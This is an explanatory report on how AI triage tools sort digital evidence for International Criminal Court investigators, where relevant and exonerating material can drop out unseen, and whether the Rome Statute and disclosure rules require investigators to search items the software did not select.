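# Human verification of AI-assisted digital evidence review in international criminal investigations

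## What is AI triage of evidence, and why do international investigators use it?

AI triage is the use of software to rank, filter or label evidence before a person reviews it. Lawyers in large commercial lawsuits have used it for years. Investigators of war crimes, crimes against humanity and genocide adopted it later, once phones, satellites and social media had given them more material than their staff could read or watch. It creates an oversight problem, because a person who works only from the software's selection never sees the rest of the evidence.

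The main setting is the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, a permanent court that tries individuals for these crimes. Its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, dates from 1998 and took effect in July 2002. The Court acts only where national courts are unwilling or unable to. Its Office of the Prosecutor (OTP) investigates and prosecutes. The OTP organises its work by "situation", the Court's word for a conflict or territory that may lead to individual cases. Bochnakian (2026), in *Resilient Justice*, counts twelve situations under investigation at the end of 2025.

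UN investigative bodies and national war-crimes units do similar work. The UN bodies gather and preserve evidence but have no court of their own, so they pass it to prosecutors who can take it to court. One of them, UNITAD, investigated the crimes of Islamic State in Iraq, and several of the people and working practices behind the ICC's current systems came from there. National war-crimes units are the police and prosecutors who bring such cases before domestic courts.

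### From a phone to a courtroom

A resident of a shelled town who films the damage on her phone can send the video to the Court through OTPLink, a web portal that the OTP opened in May 2023. She can give her name or stay anonymous, add the date, and mark the place on a map. Just Security's *Digital Evidence Collection at the Int’l Criminal Court*, written in the portal's first months, reports that at launch a submission could hold up to 1,000 files and nearly 4 gigabytes, and that the interface was only in English. The portal starts a digital chain of custody, a record of how the Office received and handled the file. The video then goes into eVault, the Office's cloud store.

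After the software receives and stores the file, its next steps affect who will see it. Just Security lists automatic transcription and translation, facial identification, pattern identification, and analysis of video and images among the functions of the OTP's wider evidence platform. If all of these run on the woman's video, the software will have transcribed and translated her words, and perhaps matched a face in the crowd to one in other footage, before any investigator watches it. An investigator who later searches for the name of the town is searching that machine transcript. RelativityOne, a commercial program for reviewing large collections of files, helps staff sort the material and find what is relevant to a case. The video may appear near the top of someone's results, or it may stay in storage unwatched.

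If a person picks out the video, people do most of the remaining work. *The law in action* (2024), the annual report of the ICC Office of the Prosecutor (OTP) for the year to October 2024, describes how analysts try to establish where footage was shot and whether it is misleading. Prosecutors then decide whether to give the video to the defence, and under which heading. In the case against Rodrigo Duterte, the former president of the Philippines, the OTP handed over 1,303 items between 7 July and 18 December 2025. The Inquirer's *Evidence vs Duterte now more than 1,000* (2026) reports that the OTP classed 906 of them as incriminating, 389 as material that the defence may inspect under the Court's Rule 77, and eight as potentially exonerating.

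In the last stage, the parties argue before the trial chamber about whether the video is genuine. Duterte's lawyers want the judges to require more systematic technical and expert checks of online videos and posts. SunStar's *ICC prosecution insists digital evidence be verified case-by-case* reports that the prosecution opposed this in a filing of 4 September 2026 and asked for case-by-case assessment, but accepted that anonymous or technically complex media may need forensic examination. The dispute covers only items that a party wants to use, so it does not extend to videos that no one took out of storage.

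### The Office's systems, and what it has disclosed about them

OTPLink and eVault belong to Project Harmony, the OTP's overhaul of its evidence systems. Thorne (2025), in *Artificial Sanctions*, dates the launch to 2022, while Just Security reports that the Prosecutor, Karim Khan, who had previously run UNITAD, announced it in February 2023. The Office undertook the overhaul partly because it depended on old tools that their makers no longer developed or supported. A European Union grant paid for much of the new system, and Microsoft, the consultancy Accenture and their joint venture Avanade helped to build it. The Court signed a five-year contract in 2022 to use RelativityOne for evidence review, at 2.5 million dollars. Thorne puts the cost of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, at a further 1.2 million.

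In the ICC statement that announced OTPLink, Khan wrote that AI and machine learning (software that learns patterns from examples) would streamline "the traditional manual review process", let the Office handle larger volumes, and cut the time needed to review and act on information. This could mean that people still look at everything and the software helps them do it faster, for instance by translating a document they would otherwise have to send to a linguist. It could also mean that the software lets them skip some items entirely. These two uses have very different implications for human oversight.

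David Hasman leads the OTP's e-discovery team, which makes incoming files searchable and prepares them for disclosure. In Steinbrunner's interview with him, *How AI Visionary David Hasman Helps the International Criminal Court*, his examples of AI are machine translation, speech-to-text, and tools that pick out social media accounts and particular words across a collection. He stresses that this kind of AI "is not a button you just push" and needs skilled staff. The undated interview appeared on the blog of the company that sells RelativityOne, so it would be unlikely to dwell on failures. It does not cover how staff treat the items that the tools do not bring up.

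Kyunghyang Shinmun, a South Korean daily, reported in February 2026 that the OTP uses RelativityOne's AI functions to identify material highly relevant to a case. The same article also said the ICC was still discussing whether to use AI directly in selecting evidence. Both could be true if the current tools only search and rank material while staff select the evidence, but that is a guess.

To judge the triage, an outsider would need to know how often it misses relevant items and how much of the material a person ever opens. Neither the launch statement nor the interview gives either figure. As Thorne points out, the 2024 annual report gives totals for OTPLink but doesn't break them down into text, images, audio and video. The report also describes the Office's analysts sifting "vast amounts of data" themselves and doesn't mention software that ranks it first.

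The systems may also not survive in their present form. Anderson's *US sanctions against the ICC* (2026) reported that on 9 October 2026 the US government imposed sanctions on the Court as a whole and gave it a six-month ultimatum. If the Court has not met American demands after 180 days, US companies may no longer do business with it. General licences allow a range of ongoing services, including email and web hosting, until April 2027, according to Cybernews' *US sanctions on the ICC strengthen the case for European tech sovereignty* (2026). It is uncertain how far those licences protect the evidence platform. The Court had already replaced Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German-made alternative, but the University of Reading's *ICC stops use of Microsoft expert comment* noted that the announcements left open whether Project Harmony would move too.

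Thorne had worked through this scenario in early 2025. He argued that the Office might download its evidence to its own storage, but it would then lose the AI functions, and investigations would slow substantially. He suggested borrowing a platform such as Hansken, which the Dutch government built for its own criminal investigations and several other European countries have adopted. He also wanted a fallback that relied less on technology and more on people. An office that can no longer review its evidence without a supplier's software has a problem with independence as well as accuracy.

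### How much material there is

The volumes explain most of the appeal. They are also easy to misread, because the published figures count different things.

| Figure | Period | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44,705 files | May to October 2023 | Files in 10,528 OTPLink submissions | Thorne |
| 401,488 files | October 2023 to October 2024 | Files in 74,803 OTPLink submissions | ICC Office of the Prosecutor |
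| About 57 terabytes | 2025 | Electronic evidence in storage: either the year's intake or the total held | Kyunghyang Shinmun |
| Over 4.3 million items | Not given | Items that staff sort and search with RelativityOne's AI functions | Kyunghyang Shinmun |
| Over two and a half years of video | Not given | Running time of footage from Iraq | Steinbrunner |

The OTPLink counts are the most reliable because they come from the Office's own reports. Files arrived three to four times as fast in the second period as in the first, after adjusting for the second period's greater length. Most submissions were probably not useful as evidence. Of the 74,803 submissions in the year to October 2024, the Office characterised 59,399, almost 80%, as general correspondence. In the portal's first months, it had categorised only 99 submissions as evidence and set aside 693 for further review.

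In 2024, the Office related 37,200 submissions to an open investigation or to a preliminary examination, the stage at which it decides whether to investigate. It also classed 59,399 submissions as general correspondence. Together, these figures exceed the total number of submissions by 21,796, so at least that many submissions concerned a matter before the Office and were also labelled "general correspondence". Many may have been campaign letters, and the label may have been right nearly every time. But this early sorting decision has large consequences, and the report does not indicate whether staff or software made it.

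The two larger figures are reliable only as orders of magnitude. Both come from Kyunghyang Shinmun, which cites the OTP's 2025 annual report, *Resilient Justice in Every Step*, launched on 1 December 2025. The newspaper writes of 57 terabytes stored "last year", which could mean what arrived in 2025 or everything the Office held by then. Its figure of 4.3 million items could cover the whole collection in RelativityOne or only the part on which staff have used the AI functions. If it covers the whole collection and an item is roughly a file, then the some 446,000 files from OTPLink's first seventeen months make up about a tenth of it. The rest would have come through other channels or during a very busy 2025.

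Hasman mentioned more than two and a half years of consecutive video from Iraq. The context suggests he was referring to his time at UNITAD, which would make this UN material and not part of the ICC's total. One person watching eight hours a day, every day, would need more than seven and a half years to watch it all.

Hasman observed that most of the Court's earlier work dealt with conflicts that were over or dormant, whereas newer situations such as Ukraine are active and bring satellite images, intercepted communications and phone traffic. The Ukraine investigation covers alleged crimes from 21 November 2013 onward and followed referrals by 43 states in the spring of 2022. By January 2026 it had led to six public arrest warrants, according to Bochnakian. While the war continues, new material can arrive faster than staff can review what they already have. In remarks quoted by Kyunghyang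 Shinmun, the OTP has described the pressure of investigating crimes in real time. Under its strategic plan for 2026 to 2029, the Court intends to use AI to speed up the processing of evidence.

Some of this volume follows from the Office's own choices. Article 15 of the Rome Statute allows anyone to send the Prosecutor information about crimes. These communications rose from about 1,386 in the year to October 2023 to 15,404 in the year after. The Office's portal, OTPLink, had made them easier to send, but the war in Gaza began in the same month as the second count, so the portal is very unlikely to be the only cause. Still, Hasman summarizes the Office's technological goals as "ingest more data", and being able to sort more material gives the Office less reason to limit what it collects. Taking in less would reduce the sorting but risk losing evidence that investigators can't get elsewhere.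 Just Security gives the example of Afghanistan, which investigators could not enter and where outside submissions might be nearly all the evidence they would ever get.

### What the software leaves behind

The evidence set is all the digital items that an investigating body holds for a case or situation. Triage divides it into the selected set, which the software puts forward for human review, and the unselected set, which is everything else. Under full review, a person looks at every item in the evidence set, whether or not the software selected it. Full access is much weaker because it only requires that a person can open and search every item, so an office can truthfully claim it even if no one has opened most of the files.

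Recall and precision measure how well a selection has worked. Recall is the share of all relevant items that the selection contains. Precision is the share of selected items that are relevant. For example, an evidence set might contain 1,000 items, of which 50 are relevant. If the software selects 100 items and 45 of them are relevant, recall is 45 out of 50, or 90%, and precision is 45 out of 100, or 45%.

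Investigators who read the 100 selected items can work out the precision, because they see that 55 are irrelevant, but they cannot work out the recall without knowing that the other 900 items include five relevant ones. Having access to the full collection helps only if they think of the right search. The number of missed items also grows with the size of the collection. At the same rates, the AI would miss about 21,500 relevant items in a collection of 4.3 million.

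The five missing items may also differ in importance from the 45 that the software found. They may be duplicates of things the investigators already have. But one may be a video that puts the suspect in another town on the day of the killings, which would matter because the Prosecutor has a legal duty to look for evidence of innocence as well as guilt. The score is 90% in either case, which leaves the question of what a person must do about the 900 items left behind.

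## How does the software choose what investigators see, and where does evidence drop out?

Triage usually involves extracting files, converting speech and foreign languages into searchable text, detecting things in images, searching, ranking or labelling, and finally applying a cut-off. The order varies, and this describes such systems in general because the OTP has published little about its own arrangement. An item can go unselected because a model scored it low, but also because an archive would not open, a phone call was transcribed as nonsense, or an investigator searched for a spelling that the translation software doesn't use. In the last three cases, nobody judged the item irrelevant, and there may be no sign that it is missing.

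### Opening files and removing duplicates

The software separates the contents of a seized phone or an uploaded archive into individual files and extracts their text and metadata (date, place, device). It unpacks zip files and attachments, and uses optical character recognition to turn the words in scans and photographs into text. It may extract nothing from a password-protected archive or a file from an obscure messaging app. In that case the file stays in storage, but no word search will find its contents.

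Partial failures are harder to notice. Shill's *Detection of Hate and Threat in Digital Forensics* (2026) lists low resolution, compression, unusual fonts, covered letters and deliberate manipulation as causes of recognition errors in forensic images. Shill's system also analyses the messages around a picture, but only those in the same thread and within 120 seconds of it. This limit keeps out unrelated chatter, but if someone posts a photograph of a burnt house and writes three minutes later who set the fire, the software will analyse the photograph without that message.

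To find exact duplicates, software computes a hash, a short code derived from a file's entire content, and keeps one copy for each code. This rarely loses content, but it can lose context, such as the link to a second person who had the same video on their phone, or a different sender or caption on the second copy. Removing near-duplicates is riskier, because one version of a clip may have ten extra seconds at the end that matter.

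### Turning speech into text

Speech recognition software turns audio into a transcript, usually with time codes. Researchers score it by word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. The rate can exceed 100% if the software adds many words.

Speech recognition accuracy depends heavily on the language. *WaxalNet* (Olufemi, Babatunde and colleagues, 2026) tested several models, including OpenAI's widely used Whisper, on spontaneous speech in 19 African languages. Acholi is spoken in northern Uganda and Lingala in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and the ICC has brought cases from both places.

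| Language | Whisper large-v3 | Best model without extra training | Best model after training on this test's speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acholi | Not supported | 51.7% | 33.1% |
| Amharic | 117.3% | 34.1% | 25.0% |
| Fula | Not supported | 52.7% | 37.4% |
| Lingala | 78.4% | 29.5% | 30.1% |
| Tigrinya | Not supported | 61.3% | 37.0% |

A word error rate of 33% also counts hesitations and other harmless slips, so it doesn't mean that a third of the meaning is gone. But the speakers were describing pictures in short clips, while a recording from a war may contain shouting, gunfire, radio static and several people talking at once. Olufemi and colleagues consider the error rates too high for high-stakes uses without further validation.

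*Where Are We At with Automatic Speech Recognition for the Bambara Language?* (2026) reports a 121% error rate for Whisper large-v3 on Bambara, which is widely spoken in Mali, another country where the ICC has investigated. Two Meta models whose training included only a negligible amount of Bambara did far better. *Whisper-Based Speech Transcription from Videos Across Multiple Languages for Cross-Cultural Understanding* (2026) reports error rates mostly between 25% and 30% for videos in seven languages, without tuning.

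These averages hide the recordings that a search would miss entirely. In a test of 25 languages with little training data, *LoASR-Bench* (2026) found that models frequently mistook one language or script for another. One model in the tests by Olufemi and colleagues produced runaway English text for 124 of 638 Luganda clips. A search for a Luganda word would miss all of them. Another model transcribed the start of a clip in Soga, a Ugandan language, correctly and then repeated the word "emiti" more than 100 times. The frequency of such loops depends on the software. They affected only 0.6% to 1.2% of clips with two small versions of Whisper, and almost none with models of a different design.

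### Translating the transcript

Machine translation converts the speech recogniser's transcript, including any mistakes, into a language the staff can read. *VākQA* (2026) measured how transcription mistakes affected answers to spoken factual questions in Telugu, a major Indian language. In one question, the recogniser transcribed the word for ringworm incorrectly, and a language model answered "heat" instead of "fungus". Overall, machine transcripts with a word error rate of about 30% led to worse answers for 11.9% of questions and better ones for 4.8%.

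Translation alone caused a larger drop in that test, lowering the average answer score from 3.63 to 2.74 even when the Telugu text was correct. Transcribing and then translating gave scores between 2.44 and 2.80. Answering quiz-like questions is quite different from recognising a threat in an intercepted call, so the figures indicate the kind of loss to expect but are a poor guide to its size.

Part of this loss is avoidable. A speech recogniser normally produces several candidate transcripts, but the pipeline passes on only the highest-scoring one. *When End-to-End is Overkill* (2025) found that the most accurate transcript produced the best translation in only 45.35% of cases. An office could keep the other candidates and search them too, but this would return more false hits.

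### Detecting objects, faces and events

For images and video, the software usually analyzes still frames sampled from the footage and returns labels, descriptions or possible matches. It may miss an object that is too small or dark to detect, or an event that falls between two sampled frames. Face recognition converts each face into a list of numbers and reports pairs whose numbers are close enough to meet a threshold that someone has to set. It may therefore fail to report a match for a suspect filmed in profile under a helmet.

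There seems to be no recent published accuracy test on war-crimes footage, and the nearest test uses footage from ordinary policing. In *From Weapons to Events*, Mustafa and Husain (2026) ran four systems on 27 published recordings from UK police body cameras, 118 minutes in total. Each system had to find events from a fixed list of 16 types, such as handcuffing or Taser use. The best system scored 63.1 out of 100 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. Between 13.6% and 29.5% of the events the systems reported had no support in the footage.

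Scores fell to between 37.8 and 49.7 on recordings full of shouting or crowd noise. There were only three of these, but they are probably the most like a video of an attack on a town. The systems also did worse on recordings longer than five minutes than on those under two minutes. In a war-crimes case, who gave an order may matter as much as what the order was, but even the best system attributed 27.7% of utterances to the wrong kind of speaker, for instance to an officer instead of a member of the public.

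Software can also widen what investigators see. *Objects of violence* (2020) describes an inquiry into a battle in Ukraine. An experienced researcher had spent three weeks collecting 37 relevant YouTube videos. A program called Mtriage gathered about 600 with a few search terms and scanned them for tanks in roughly four hours. The two numbers aren't comparable, because nobody had checked whether the 600 were relevant. Still, a person working alone would probably never have opened most of them.

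### Searching

A keyword search returns items that contain the typed words. Semantic search converts the query and every item into lists of numbers that represent meaning, then returns the items whose numbers are closest to the query's. A search for "execution" may therefore also find "they shot him by the wall". Both methods rely on the text from earlier steps, so a search for a village will fail if the transcript has the wrong name. Names with several transliterations cause the same problem even when the transcript is good.

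In *MULTI-CASE*, Fischer, Metz and colleagues (2024) built an investigative system and demonstrated it on a war-crimes case study. The system combines both kinds of search with filters for place and other metadata, and with a model that marks names and other details in the text. They found the standard categories of person, place and organisation too coarse for investigators and added others, such as events. Metadata filters need particular care because a search limited to March will leave out a March video if its date is missing or the phone's clock was wrong.

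Newer tools let a language model run the searches and summarise what it finds, so the investigator may read a summary and never see the list of results. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies of AI in investigations that use publicly available material and in related cyber work. Researchers had measured how often the finished output contained invented content for only one system. The rate was 4%, under favourable conditions that others could not reproduce. The measurement didn't cover how much relevant material the summaries left out.

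### Technology-assisted review: learning from examples

In technology-assisted review, a model learns from human relevance decisions and ranks the remaining items. It works as a loop:

1. Reviewers label some initial items, the seed set, as relevant or irrelevant.
2. The software trains a model on these labels. A simple model gives each word a weight, positive if it appears more often in relevant items.
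3. The model scores every unreviewed item, and the software puts the highest-scoring ones in the next batch.
4. Reviewers read and label that batch.
5. The software adds the new labels to the training data, retrains the model and ranks the rest again.

The loop continues until someone decides that further batches aren't worth reading. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, used a version that retrains after every decision. They also tested a version that learns from a fixed sample of 2,000 labelled documents and then ranks the rest without further human labels.

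The method needs reviewers who apply the same standard throughout, and examples of every kind of item that matters. Cameron points out in *Gen AI TAR* that when a reviewer wrongly marks a document irrelevant, it drops out of the results and also becomes a training example for the model. The model then gives similar documents lower scores, so reviewers are less likely to see them and correct the error.

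### Review by a language model with written criteria

A language model can work from instructions instead of examples. Lawyers already write a review protocol that tells human reviewers what counts as relevant, and *Beyond the Bar* describes giving a similar document to GPT-4 in a live legal matter. The model compares each item with the criteria and labels it, for example as "responsive" (the term for relevant in civil litigation) or "marginal". People have to write the criteria, test them on a sample and revise them. An ambiguous sentence in the criteria may lead the model to make much the same mistake across the whole evidence set, whereas a team of reviewers will interpret it in different ways.

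Measured accuracy can be high. In *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, Keeling, Mangum and colleagues tested aiR, a language-model tool from Relativity, which also makes the review program the OTP uses. On 1,600 documents from one past legal matter, aiR had 89% recall and 85% precision.

A larger test by the law firm Redgrave in 2026 produced a more disputed result. It used 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid industry to compare aiR, which uses a language model, with Relativity's older technology-assisted review tool, used by a team of 24 people. An expert read a random 1,000 documents and marked 73 as relevant. Of these, aiR had found 64 (87.7% recall) and the team had found 47 (64.4%). Precision was 28.6% for aiR and 39.2% for the team. According to Cameron, the aiR review took 18 hours of one lawyer's time, against 1,123 hours for the team.

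Cormack and Grossman reanalysed the data and argue that the two recall figures measure different things. The team's figure includes only documents that the reviewers also accepted. The reviewers had rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered relevant, a loss the ranking software could not have prevented. Without the reviewers' decisions, the older tool's recall was 97.2% and the language model's was 88%. When only documents the reviewers accepted were counted for both, the figures were 64% and 59.5%, respectively.

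This corrects the headline but doesn't make the older tool better at triage. It selected 34,409 of the 45,004 documents, about three-quarters, and a selection that large will rarely miss much. Judging by its precision, the language model flagged only about 22%. Cormack and Grossman's own method, trained on 2,000 labels, roughly matched the language model. They have an interest in that comparison, but this doesn't weaken the case for testing both tools on the same task.

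All these recall figures also depend on who judged relevance. In earlier studies that Cormack and Grossman cite, pairs of professional reviewers agreed on only 16% to 35% of the documents that at least one of them had marked relevant. Redgrave's expert changed his mind about ten documents after seeing the language model's reasons.

War-crimes material is very different from the documents used in these tests. The opioid files are business documents about a scandal that the press had covered widely, which may have helped the language model. Research on technology-assisted review relies on similar collections. *A Generalised and Adaptable Reinforcement Learning Stopping Method* (2025) lists emails from Enron and from Jeb Bush's time as governor of Florida, Reuters news articles and medical research reviews as widely used test sets. None of them resembles a set of phone videos in four languages,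 so an office could only guess at its own recall from the published figures.

### The cut-off, and ranking against filtering

In the last step, the software uses scores or labels to select what investigators see. The selection can depend heavily on the cutoff, as *SESR-Eval* (2025) found when it tested language models on screening the abstracts of research papers. At the loosest cutoff, the software missed no relevant papers (recall 1.00), but precision was 0.12. At the strictest, with the same scores, precision rose to 0.50, but the software missed about three-quarters of the relevant papers (recall 0.23).

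Some tools give little control over this choice. In the opioid test, aiR offered only two workable cut-offs. Reaching 88% recall required including documents labelled "marginal" and those in an "error" category, which presumably held documents the tool had failed to process. The stricter cut-off could therefore exclude a document because of a technical fault.

Ranking orders the whole evidence set and keeps every item reachable. A reviewer who doubts the cut-off can keep reading, and staff can rank everything again by new criteria when the case changes. Filtering removes items from view. Hiding everything labelled irrelevant is filtering, but so are removing duplicates and restricting a search by date. In Cormack and Grossman's analysis, the ranking methods reached 100% recall if reviewers read far enough down the list, while aiR's labels never did.

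In practice, a ranking can work much like a filter. If investigators read only the top 20,000 of 4.3 million items, they will never see the item at position 3,000,000, even though it remains in the collection. Recordings make this worse, because a person can skim a page of text but has to listen to audio in order. *Cross-language Information Retrieval* (2021) notes this difficulty and describes MATERIAL, a US research programme in which systems had to select a set of relevant documents instead of ranking them. A file with no usable text may also get no meaningful score, so even a system that only ranks can effectively filter out files in its earlier steps.

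### How small losses combine

Suppose someone in a recording describes a killing in a language that the software supports poorly. As an illustration, say the key phrase has a 90% chance of surviving transcription and a 90% chance of surviving translation, and the recording then has an 85% chance of ranking high enough for a person to see it. If the errors are independent, the chance that the recording gets through all three steps is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.85, or about 69%. Investigators would miss roughly three such recordings in ten, though no single step loses more than 15%.

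The errors are probably not independent, since the same bad microphone or unfamiliar dialect causes trouble at every step. With the same three rates, overall survival could be anywhere from 0.65, if no recording fails at more than one step, to 0.85, if all the failures fall on the same recordings. Linked errors tend to raise overall survival, but they also concentrate the losses. Suppose 80% of recordings are clear, with survival rates of 0.98, 0.98 and 0.95 at the three steps, and the other 20% are difficult, with rates of 0.58, 0.58 and 0.45. The average rates are still 0.9, 0.9 and 0.85, and overall survival rises to about 0.76, but only 15% of the difficult recordings survive all three steps, compared with 91% of the clear ones. If the difficult recordings come mostly from one ethnic group or one side of the conflict, the selected set will give a distorted picture of what happened.

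Multiplying the rates gives the exact survival rate, without assuming that the steps are independent, if each step was tested on the items that survived the steps before it. Developers often test translation on clean text instead. If the translation rate is 0.9 on clean text but 0.8 on real transcripts, survival in the original example falls to 0.61.

Investigators are more likely to see evidence of an event if more than one person recorded it. If two people did, and each recording has an independent 0.69 chance of reaching investigators, the probability that at least one reaches them is about 0.90. Two copies of one recording don't give this benefit, because the same software will usually make the same mistake on both.

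### Why exonerating evidence is at special risk

Many phones may record a massacre, but there may be only one video of the suspect at a wedding in another town that afternoon. If the software misses that video, investigators have no other recording of the alibi.

The selection criteria add to the problem. Investigators write them early, when they have a theory of who did what, and naturally describe what would prove it. Shill's forensic system, for example, has nine labels for harmful content, including threats, weapons and criminal admissions, and a tenth for "neutral or contextual" content, but none for material that might clear someone. The wedding video would most likely count as neutral, and so might a commander's message telling his men to let prisoners go. An investigator who sorted by harm would find both near the bottom of the list.

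Technology-assisted review can produce the same bias without anyone writing it down. If almost all the examples that reviewers mark as relevant are incriminating, the model learns to rank similar material highly. It ranks alibi evidence low, so reviewers don't label any, and the model never gets the examples that would correct it. Training data is scarce even for incriminating material. *Objects of violence* reports that a researcher needed a week to find 173 images of one type of grenade, and describes using computer-generated pictures to train a detector. Examples of alibis are even harder to find because alibis have no common appearance.

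Some exonerating evidence is more likely to be missed or misread than the rest. A model that ranks by topic should bring up a video of a different unit carrying out the killing, because it shows the same place, weapons and victims as the prosecution's own evidence. The risk is greatest for items that contain none of the case's vocabulary and for speech whose meaning depends on context. For example, "take care of them" can be an order to kill or an order to protect. A human or machine translator may settle on one meaning, and later steps then treat it as what the speaker said.

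Written criteria can reduce the risk, because a language model can use them to look for something that nobody has an example of. In the opioid test, a document counted as relevant if it showed either compliance with the rules or a violation of them. But neither Cameron nor Cormack and Grossman report recall separately for the documents that showed compliance, and high overall recall could hide low recall for those documents. When Keeling and colleagues had a language model sort documents by specific issue, the results were more mixed than for plain relevance. Whether a document is exonerating is harder to judge than most issues, because it depends on what the defence will argue, and early in an investigation there may be no suspect or defence yet.

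## Does the law require investigators to look at everything?

No provision in the ICC's treaty or rules requires a person to inspect every item the Prosecutor holds. But the Prosecutor must investigate evidence of innocence as seriously as evidence of guilt, and must give exonerating evidence to the defence. An office that never searched the items not selected for review would struggle to meet either duty. The law does not specify how thorough this search must be, but it is probably best read as requiring a reasonable search, which would rule out one designed only to find proof of guilt.

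### What the treaty and the rules require

The main duties come from two articles of the Rome Statute and three of the Court's procedural rules.

| Provision | What it provides | Must a person inspect every item? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 54(1)(a) | The Prosecutor must investigate incriminating and exonerating circumstances equally | No, but the Prosecutor must look for both |
| Article 67(2) | The Prosecutor must disclose evidence that he or she believes is exonerating | Disputed for items nobody has opened |
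| Rule 76 | The Prosecutor must give the defence the names and earlier statements of prosecution witnesses | No, but someone has to find the statements |
| Rule 77 | The Prosecutor must let the defence inspect certain material, including anything material to preparing its case | Not expressly, but the duty doesn't depend on belief |
| Rule 83 | The Prosecutor may ask the judges for a ruling under Article 67(2) | No |

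Article 54(1)(a) of the International Criminal Court's Rome Statute requires the Prosecutor to "extend the investigation to cover all facts and evidence relevant" to criminal responsibility. This applies even to evidence that the Office of the Prosecutor doesn't hold, such as papers in a ministry's archive or videos on strangers' phones, and no office could inspect all of that. "Cover" therefore has to mean something less than inspecting each item, even though nobody can be sure that a file is irrelevant without looking at it. The Office's code of conduct also sets a standard of reasonableness. Its *Chapter 3. Specific duties* requires staff to make "all necessary and reasonable enquiries".

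The word "equally" may constrain AI triage more than the word "all". The code applies it to every step in planning and conducting an investigation, which surely includes choosing what the software looks for. If an office's selection criteria describe only incriminating material, it could read every item the software selects and still have searched for only one side of the case. If a test showed that the software found 90% of the incriminating items and 50% of the exonerating ones, the gap might not prove a breach, because the article governs how the Prosecutor investigates and doesn't guarantee equal results. But an office that knew about the gap and did nothing would have a much harder time defending itself.

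Rule 76 of the International Criminal Court's *Rules of Procedure and Evidence* covers "any prior statements" by witnesses the Prosecutor intends to call, which can include material the software did not select. If a witness once described the same attack to an activist with a camera, and that recording is in storage with a useless transcript, the Office may not know it has an earlier account to compare with the testimony. Lawyers could argue about whether such an interview counts as a statement under the rule. Either way, the Office needs to search for each witness by name, in every likely spelling, rather than rely on the software's ranking.

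Rule 77 covers material that the Prosecutor intends to use as evidence, material that is important for preparing the defence, and anything that came from or belonged to the accused. The defence may inspect the last group regardless of relevance, subject to the usual restrictions on disclosure. This includes a phone seized from the suspect, even if the software ranked everything on it at the bottom. Whether an item is material to preparing the defence doesn't depend on the Prosecutor's opinion. In July 2008, in the case against Thomas Lubanga, the Appeals Chamber read this category broadly to include anything relevant to preparing the defence. An alibi video would therefore qualify from the day investigators received it, even if nobody had opened it.

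A failure to search could breach Rule 77 even if Article 67(2) applied only to what someone had read. Unless the defence gets access to the whole collection, the Prosecutor can't offer an item for inspection without knowing that it matters. This matters in practice because the OTP uses Rule 77 far more often than it labels items potentially exonerating. In the Duterte disclosures, the ratio was almost fifty to one.

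### The problem of the unopened file

Article 67(2) applies to evidence in the Prosecutor's possession or control that "he or she believes" shows innocence, lessens guilt or may affect the credibility of prosecution evidence. The Prosecutor cannot hold such a belief about a file that nobody has opened, even if it is a wedding video that gives the suspect an alibi.

The narrow reading, that the duty covers only what the Office has found, fits the words best. The drafters could have written "evidence which shows innocence", and Rule 77 does use an objective test for material important to the defence. The verb "disclose" also suggests that someone has already identified the material to hand over. Article 54 of the Statute deals separately with investigation, so there is no need to read a duty to search into a provision on disclosure.

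The wider reading is that possessing material creates a duty to search it. Otherwise, an office could reduce its disclosure obligations by reading less, and software that hid exonerating evidence would also remove the duty to disclose it. In Lubanga, the Trial Chamber called disclosure of exonerating material "a fundamental aspect of the accused's right to a fair trial", as quoted in a January 2015 filing published by the International Criminal Court (2015). That right would offer little protection if it depended on which files a reviewer happened to notice.

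The phrase "possession or control" doesn't settle whether the Prosecutor must search everything the Office holds. It has a use even on the narrow reading, which requires no such search. The Prosecutor may firmly believe that a government holds exonerating documents but have no power to hand them over, and the phrase excludes those documents from the duty to disclose.

ICC decisions offer some support for each side. According to the International Nuremberg Principles Academy's *E-Procedure* (2025), a study of digital evidence at the Court, the Trial Chamber in Lubanga clarified in 2008 that the disclosure duty applies to all information in the Prosecutor's possession or control. This supports the wider reading, although it concerns which information the duty covers more than how thoroughly anyone must examine it.

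The case against Uhuru Kenyatta, then Kenya's new president, gives it more direct support. On 26 April 2013, Trial Chamber V reprimanded the prosecution for disclosing an affidavit late. The judges also ordered the prosecution to review its case file and certify by 21 May that it had done so (Women's Initiatives for Gender Justice, 2013). They evidently thought the prosecution had to go back and look for things it had missed. The case record lists a certification on the day of the deadline and a defence response three weeks later (International Criminal Court, 2013).

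Kenyatta should not be read as an order for full review of a modern evidence set. The judges allowed 25 days, and an office with 4.3 million items would have to review 172,000 a day to finish in that time. A case file is also likely much smaller than everything the Office holds on a situation, and a party can certify that it has "reviewed" a file without saying whether people read each page or ran searches.

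Other decisions support the narrow reading. At the pre-trial stage in Lubanga, the International Criminal Court rejected a defence request for full access to the prosecution's investigation file. It left the parties to exchange potentially exonerating and other relevant material. Under this approach, the prosecution selects what to disclose from its file. But the decision also strengthens the case for a duty to search, because if the defence can't go through the file, only the prosecution can find what is in it.

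In July 2015, a party in the Kenyan case against William Ruto and Joshua Sang argued that judges must allow the prosecution a "margin of deference" in carrying out Article 54(1)(a). In the filing, published by the International Criminal Court (2015), the party relied on the Banda case, in which a trial chamber had claimed the power to review the prosecution's compliance. The party also argued that the defence needed "tangible support" for its claim that certain material was exonerating. The filing was not a ruling, but if judges required such support for claims about unread files, the defence could hardly ever provide it, because nobody would know what was in them.

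The closest precedent comes from the International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda, whose disclosure rule covered exonerating material within the prosecutor's "actual knowledge", which is at least as narrow as "believes". In the Karemera case, the prosecution had put its documents into a searchable electronic collection that the defence could use. The appeal judges held in 2006 that this wasn't enough and that the prosecution had to actively review its material for exonerating evidence, even though the rule referred only to knowledge. The ICC doesn't have to follow this decision, and the judges were not deciding whether software could do the reviewing.

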